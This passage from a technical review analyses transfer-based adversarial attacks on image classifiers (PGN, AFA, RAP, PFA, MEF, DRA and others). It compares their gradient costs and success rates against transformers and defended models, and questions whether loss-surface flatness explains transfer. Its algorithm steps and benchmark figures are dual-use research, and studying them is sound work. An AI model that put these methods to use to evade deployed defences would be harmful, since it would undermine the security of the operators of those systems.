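1. g₀ is the gradient at x₀.
2. g₁ is the gradient a short distance downhill from x₀.
3. g₂ is the gradient at x₂, a short distance from x₀ in the direction opposite to g₁ − g₀. To a first approximation, the gradient gets longer fastest in this direction.
4. g₃ is the gradient a short distance downhill from x₂.

The differences g₁ − g₀ and g₃ − g₂ are finite-difference estimates of curvature. The first version of AFA added a multiple of them to g₀, but the combined gradient changed sign after about seven steps, according to Zhang and colleagues. They therefore added the other three gradients as well:

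g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + λ(½(g₁ − g₀) + ½(g₃ − g₂))

In AFA, λ is half the step size, which is about 0.003 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each difference therefore has a weight of about 0.0016, while each gradient has a weight of 1. As a result, AFA's update is almost exactly a sum of first derivatives, even though the method estimates second derivatives.

This changes the direction in which the second pixel moves in the two-pixel example. With all the distances equal to 1, the four gradients average to (0.93, 0.92), so AFA increases both pixels. The steep gradient g₂ outweighs the downhill gradient g₁ on the second pixel. The first version of the formula with λ = 1 would give (1.01, −1.86) and decrease the second pixel, as PGN does.

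AFA also shifts its random neighbours slightly uphill, along the gradients it has recently computed. The table shows what each part contributes, starting from momentum with 20 random neighbours, for perturbations from Inception v3 at 16/255.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours only | 79.9% | 75.5% | 43.2% | 46.0% |
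| PGN | 85.6% | 81.6% | 46.2% | 50.7% |
| AFA without shifted neighbours | 87.2% | 87.2% | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| AFA | 90.1% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 55.4% |

Using the four gradients improves on neighbourhood averaging by 5 to 12 points, and shifting the neighbours adds another 1 to 3. The first improvement must come almost entirely from averaging gradients at more points, because the curvature terms have so little weight.

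### Costs and conflicting success rates

The attacks differ greatly in how many gradients they compute for each image. The table uses the settings above and, for RAP, the settings from its original paper.

| Attack | What it treats as flatness | Second derivatives | Gradients per step | Total gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Nothing | None | 1 | 10 |
| Neighbourhood averaging | Nothing explicit | None | 20 | 200 |
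| Variance tuning | Nothing explicit | None | 21 | 210 |
| PGN | Short gradients nearby | Finite difference along the gradient | 40 | 400 |
| NHTR | Low curvature along the gradient | In the derivation; the update averages gradients | 60 | 600 |
| AFA | Small drop in loss and short gradients nearby | Finite differences with very little weight | 80 | 800 |
| RAP | High lowest loss nearby | None | 9 after the first 100 steps | About 2,800 |

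Long and colleagues timed three of the attacks, and the running times follow the same order. For 1,000 images, PGN took 689 seconds, NHTR took 813 and RAP took 4,072.

Success rates also depend on who ran the test. Four papers measured RAP and PGN with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. They used the same two targets, an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 and an adversarially trained one.

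| Reported by | RAP, ordinary target | PGN, ordinary target | RAP, adversarially trained target | PGN, adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 79.3% | 89.5% | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Long and colleagues | 76.2% | 89.6% | 38.7% | 45.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80.1% | 89.6% | 8.3% | 46.2% |
| Niu and colleagues | 82.1% | 87.9% | 33.9% | 55.6% |

The papers agree fairly well on the ordinary target but not on the adversarially trained one, where RAP's success rate ranges from 8.3% to 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues list the same RAP settings as Ge and colleagues, except for added momentum, so the settings alone don't explain why one group's rate is almost four times the other's. Niu and colleagues report a higher rate than the others for PGN on this target, and 26.3% for plain momentum compared with Ge and colleagues' 10.9%, so Niu and colleagues' copy of the target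 was probably easier to fool. A new attack's advantage over RAP on adversarially trained networks can therefore depend heavily on which implementation of RAP the researchers used.

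## Whether flatness is what makes perturbations transfer

Attacks that search for flat maxima usually transfer better than attacks that use momentum alone. They also compute many more gradients and average over many neighbouring images, so their success doesn't show that flatness is the cause.

The best argument for flatness assumes that the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's. If the shift is at most r per pixel, the target's loss at an adversarial example is at least the lowest surrogate loss within r of that example. RAP is designed to raise this lowest loss.

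Some measurements support the argument. On Inception v3, Long and colleagues found that their attack, NHTR, ended at the flattest points, followed by PGN and then RAP. Their success rates ranked in the same order. RAP computes the most gradients of the three, so the number of gradients can't explain why it came last.

### A change of model is not a small shift

Ge and colleagues based their assumption on an analogy with training, where flat minima often generalise better. Trained weights stay fixed while the data change from the training set to the test set, much as an adversarial image stays fixed while the model changes from surrogate to target. In both cases, a flat point is safer if the new loss surface is nearly a shifted copy of the old one.

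That condition is more plausible in training than in a transfer attack. Training and test losses are both averages over many examples from the same source, so they tend to be alike. An attack with one surrogate is more like training on a single example, and the target may have a different architecture from the surrogate.

The benefit of flatness is disputed even in training. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) cite work by Dinh and colleagues showing that networks at sharp minima can still do well on test data. They also cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that found no strong correlation between flatness and generalisation, particularly in large networks.

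Niu and colleagues describe flat maxima as regions where small changes to the model's parameters hardly change the loss. But their attack, like the others, samples variations of the image while keeping the model's parameters fixed.

A two-pixel example shows how much this can matter. The surrogate's loss depends only on the first pixel. It stays at 0.1 until that pixel has risen by 0.5, climbs to 4 by the time the pixel has risen by 1, and is constant after that. The target's loss depends only on the second pixel, in the same way.

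Raising the first pixel by 1.5 brings the surrogate's loss to 4. The surrogate's surface is perfectly flat around that point, since shifting either pixel by up to 0.5 leaves the loss unchanged, yet the target's loss there is still 0.1. The target's surface is the surrogate's with the axes swapped, and no small shift turns one surface into the other.

### A bound on what transfer loses

Fan and colleagues tried to replace the analogy with a theorem. Let D be the target's loss minus the surrogate's loss at a given image. The theorem limits the average of D² at perturbed images x + d:

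average of D(x + d)² ≤ A + B + E

A = average of D(x)² + C‖d‖²‖∇D(x)‖²

B = (1 + C) × average of ‖d‖²‖∇L(x + d)‖²

E = 2 × average of ‖d‖² Σᵢ |Hᵢᵢ(x + d)|

Here L is the surrogate's loss, H is its input Hessian, and C is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data distribution.

- A measures how much the two models' losses and gradients differ at the original images. The attacker can't change it by choosing a different direction for the perturbation.
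- B grows with the surrogate's slope at the adversarial example. Fan and colleagues treat this term as the measure of flatness.
- E grows with the surrogate's curvature there, measured by the absolute diagonal entries of the Hessian.

Fan and colleagues conclude that flatness alone doesn't determine transfer, because a short gradient makes B small but can leave E large. They illustrate this with sin(x²), whose slope is zero at the peaks near x = 1.25 and x = 2.80. The second derivative is −6.3 at the first peak and −31.4 at the second, so a method that checks only the slope can't distinguish them.

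The conclusion depends on how flatness is defined. Long and colleagues measure it by curvature, so by their definition E is also a flatness term, and A, the difference between the models, is the only term in the bound that isn't. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a perturbation with a larger bound may still transfer better than one with a smaller bound.

The limit is loose for perturbations of the usual size. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changing every value by 16/255 gives ‖d‖² ≈ 593. If the surrogate's gradient has length 0.1 and C is close to 1, B alone allows the two losses to differ by about 3.4.

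The theorem can also fail if the perturbation isn't small enough, and its statement doesn't specify how small it must be. In the two-pixel example, both losses are 0.1 at the original image and both slopes are zero, so A is zero. The surrogate is perfectly flat at the adversarial example, so B and E are zero as well. The bound then implies that the losses are equal there, but they differ by 3.9.

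Fan and colleagues then conclude that the square of the target's loss is at least |L² − K|, where L is the surrogate's loss and K is the sum of the three terms. This doesn't follow. If the surrogate's loss is 2, the target's is 1 and K is 1, the formula requires 1 to be at least 3. The triangle inequality gives a weaker lower bound, that the target's root-mean-square loss is at least the surrogate's minus √K.

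They also infer from A that a surrogate only needs to make predictions close to the target's on ordinary images. But A also includes the difference between the gradients, and models can agree on all of those images without having similar gradients. A linear and a quadratic classifier could both tell 3s from 7s on Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, but perturbations didn't transfer between them.

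The TPA attack maximises the surrogate's loss while penalising the length of the gradient at random neighbours. It closely resembles PGN, which was not included in the reported comparison. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, TPA's reported success rates were 93.5% against the vision transformer ViT and 91.0% against Swin, compared with 62.6% and 60.8% for RAP.

Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, tested TPA with the same kinds of surrogate and target and got success rates of only 66.5% and 71.1%, compared with 74.4% and 70.2% for PGN. They used five neighbours instead of ten and half as many steps. The smaller number of steps is unlikely to explain the gap, since Fan and colleagues found that halving the number of steps changed success rates by less than one point.

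### Average-case and worst-case flatness

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) combine RAP's search for the worst neighbour with PGN's random sampling of neighbours. They look for a neighbourhood where the loss has a high mean and a low standard deviation, and they move each random neighbour towards a nearby point where this objective is lower. They prove that RAP and PGN are special cases of their method.

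If the loss is linear and each pixel shifts by a random amount between −r and r, the standard deviation of the loss is r‖g‖/√3, where g is the gradient. Penalising the standard deviation is therefore the same as penalising the gradient's length, as PGN does. The worst such shift lowers the loss by r times the sum of the absolute slopes.

These two measures differ greatly in high dimensions. If all the slopes are equally large, the worst-case drop is √(3n) times the standard deviation, or about 900 times for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. The worst case would be the right measure if the target differed from the surrogate in exactly the direction that weakens the attack most. There is no obvious reason for a separately trained model to differ in that way, so the average case seems more relevant.

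The attack, NCS, saves time by moving the neighbours with gradients from earlier steps. It needs 20 new gradients per step, half as many as PGN, and Qiu and colleagues claim that it transfers better. But they weight the standard deviation by only about 0.0006, so the attack almost entirely maximises the mean loss. They also found that moving neighbours according to the change between the last two gradients worked better than moving them straight downhill, although the downhill version is closer to the theory.

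Zhang and colleagues, who designed AFA, couldn't reproduce NCS's advantage over PGN. With an Inception v3 surrogate and the settings from the NCS paper, NCS fooled Inception v4 82.5% and ViT 39.4% of the time. PGN fooled them 90.5% and 50.7% of the time.

### Deceptive flatness and sharp paths

AFA is meant to avoid deceptive flatness, where a flat patch lies among sharp changes in the loss. Zhang and colleagues support it with a bound of their own. In terms of the ordinary loss, it says that the target's average loss near the adversarial example is at least

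surrogate's loss − flatness measure − disagreement between the models

The attack can increase the surrogate's loss and reduce the flatness measure, but it doesn't control the disagreement. In the two-pixel example, the surrogate's loss is 4 and the flatness measure is zero. If disagreement means the difference in loss, it is 3.9, and the guarantee falls to 0.1.

Tao and colleagues raise a different concern, that an attack can flatten the surface around a nearby low point and still leave a sharp dip on the way there. Suppose the loss is 4 at the current image and 3.8 at the low point. If it falls steadily between them, the average along the path is 3.9. If it falls steadily to 2 at the halfway point and then rises steadily, the average is 2.95, although the endpoints are the same.

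Their path flatness attack, PFA, therefore rewards a high average loss along the path:

1. Pick a random neighbour of the current image and compute its gradient.
2. Draw a short straight line downhill from that neighbour.
3. Compute the gradient at five evenly spaced points on the line and average them.
4. Add 10% of this average to 90% of the neighbour's own gradient.

Tao and colleagues call sharp paths the primary cause of poor transfer, but their results don't support such a strong claim. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, their attack, PFA, had an average success rate of 80.9% on eight other models, only 1.3 points above PGN's. Giving the path more than 10% to 20% of the weight generally made the attack worse.

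The line may also be too short to matter. It is 1.6 brightness levels long, but Tao and colleagues don't say in which norm. If they mean Euclidean length, a typical pixel in a 224 by 224 image would change by only about 0.004 levels, and the gradients along the line would be almost identical.

Both papers include plots in which their own attack ends on the flattest surface. The plots cover only a few images, and each shows the loss around one image along two random directions. The input Hessians that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured had just a few large eigenvalues among thousands, so a surface can look flat along two random directions and still curve sharply along others.

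### More gradients, more neighbours and better surrogates

Tao and colleagues gave all the sampling attacks five neighbours, which removes one source of unfairness, but the attacks still compute different numbers of gradients for each neighbour. The table gives the number of gradients per step implied by each algorithm and the average success rate on the eight targets, excluding the ResNet-50 surrogate. GRA, which has no flatness penalty, corrects the current gradient with the average gradient of the neighbours and takes smaller steps on pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign.

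| Attack | Gradients per step | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | 56.8% |
| Variance tuning | 6 | 73.5% |
| GRA | 6 | 78.1% |
| PGN | 10 | 79.6% |
| TPA | 11 | 76.8% |
| PFA | 30 | 80.9% |

GRA uses five more gradients than momentum and gains 21 points. PFA uses another 24 gradients but gains less than 3 points over GRA. Most of the improvement therefore comes from sampling neighbours, and flatness terms can account for only a small part of it.

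Niu and colleagues found that the placement of the neighbours also matters, since placing them uphill improved transfer with no extra gradients. They argue that an attack has to keep the loss both high and flat, and this result suggests that height deserves at least as much attention as flatness.

The choice of surrogate can outweigh all of this. In Tao and colleagues' results, plain momentum with a DenseNet-121 surrogate fooled seven targets 59.6% of the time on average, while PFA with an Inception v3 surrogate fooled them 53.8% of the time, despite computing 30 times as many gradients.

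### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks in a common framework. The untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, mostly on a ResNet-50 surrogate. The shared setup removes differences in step size, image set and target models, but some attacks still use more compute because they calculate many more gradients per step.

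Comparing GNP, GRA and PGN helps to separate the effect of flatness from that of sampling. GNP penalises the gradient's length without sampling neighbours, GRA samples neighbours without the penalty, and PGN does both. Their average success rates were 43.6%, 67.9% and 70.6%, respectively, compared with 38.3% for momentum alone. The penalty alone added about 5 percentage points to momentum, and sampling alone added about 30. GI-FGSM, which starts with a few large steps to build up momentum and has no flatness term, reached 44.7%, slightly more than GNP.

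The next table compares these attacks with other kinds. The overall average covers 13 models, including the surrogate. The other columns show averages of the published figures for four vision transformers and five defences.

| Attack | Approach | All models | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Baseline | 38.3% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| GNP | Gradient penalty | 43.6% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
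| RAP | Worst neighbour | 53.6% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| GRA | Random neighbours | 67.9% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| PGN | Random neighbours and gradient penalty | 70.6% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| MEF | Average flatness with conditional sampling | 77.5% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| L2T | Learned image transformations | 76.4% | 79.6% | 59.2% |
| OPS | Image transformations and random perturbations | 91.2% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Plain ensemble | Four surrogates | 66.8% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
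| CWA | Four surrogates and flatness | 59.7% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| MBA | Many sampled versions of the surrogates | 74.1% | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| DRA | Surrogate fine-tuned to the data distribution | 86.4% | 82.0% | 82.3% |

MEF (maximin expected flatness) builds on the conditional sampling of NCS. It ranked first among attacks that change only how they compute the gradient, and PGN ranked second. Flatness-based attacks are therefore among the best of this kind, although one of them, RAP, ranked below GRA, which has no flatness term.

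OPS did far better than any of them. Transforming the image before computing the gradient (by resizing it or shuffling its blocks, for example) also favours perturbations whose loss stays high when the image changes. These changes are much larger than those in a small neighbourhood, and may resemble the differences between models more closely than slight noise does. But not all transformations work equally well, and MEF slightly outperformed L2T, the second-best attack of this type.

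Ensemble attacks look better in the overall average than they should, because four of the 13 models tested are also the surrogates they use. On the transformers and defences, MEF used a single surrogate and still beat every ensemble attack in the table. CWA looks for flat maxima that several surrogates share, but it did worse than averaging the surrogates. A flatness objective can therefore make an attack weaker.

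These approaches also work well together. In Tao and colleagues' experiments on nine models, including the surrogate, an attack with random resizing and padding averaged 76.7%, PFA averaged 83.0%, and the two combined averaged 85.4%.

### Transformers and defended models

The gains from flatness-based attacks carry over to vision transformers. In the benchmark, the momentum attack fooled ViT 14.5% of the time, PGN 50.1% and MEF 68.4%. Much of this gain again comes from sampling, since GRA reached 46.3%.

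The extra gain from newer flatness measures depends on the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues found that AFA beat PGN by 6.0 points against ViT with an Inception v3 surrogate, but by only 1.0 point with a ResNet-50. Against MLP-mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, AFA's advantage with the ResNet-50 was 0.1 points.

Gains against adversarially trained models can be misleading. Many papers test networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which leaves them vulnerable to multi-step attacks. The benchmark includes another adversarially trained model, which misclassified 40.6% of images under the momentum attack, 49.0% under PGN and 47.6% under MEF. Even the weakest attacks in the benchmark gave error rates of 38% to 40%, so the model probably makes most of these errors without any attack. If so, the flatness-based attacks added only about ten percentage points to its error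 rate.

The evidence on vision-language models is more limited. Fan and colleagues report that TPA outperformed other attacks in real-world tests that included GPT-4 and Claude 3, both now several generations old. Such tests can show that an attack transfers to models that also process text, but not that flatness is the reason.

### Following the data distribution instead

Another explanation attributes transfer to the distribution of natural images. These images are thought to lie near a surface, the data manifold, that takes up only a small part of input space. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* used this to explain why training on adversarial examples, which lie off the manifold, can make a surrogate's gradients less like the target's.

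The benchmark's results for DRA, short for distribution relevant attack, are the best evidence for this view. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients match the gradient of the log-density of images in each class. If the images in a class follow a normal distribution with mean μ and the same variance σ² in every direction, the gradient at image x is

(μ − x)/σ²

The direction that makes an image less typical of its class depends only on the data distribution. Any model that has learned this distribution should become less confident in the correct label after a step in that direction, so the perturbation can transfer even if the attacker never looks for a flat maximum.

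DRA's average success rate was 86.4%, almost 9 points higher than MEF's. Its lead was largest on defended models. It succeeded 70.8% of the time against the adversarially trained model and 75.3% against the DiffPure defence, where MEF reached 44.3%. The attack itself uses ordinary momentum, but fine-tuning the surrogate takes computation that the other attacks don't need.

Matching the data distribution doesn't always help this much. IAA has a similar goal. It replaces ReLU with a smooth function and reweights the network's residual branches without retraining, but it averaged only 48.1%.

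DRA doesn't fully separate the two explanations either. Fine-tuning a surrogate to match a smooth density may also make its loss less curved, and smoother surrogates often produce perturbations that transfer better. To tell the effects apart, researchers would need to compare surrogates that are equally smooth but match the data distribution to different degrees.
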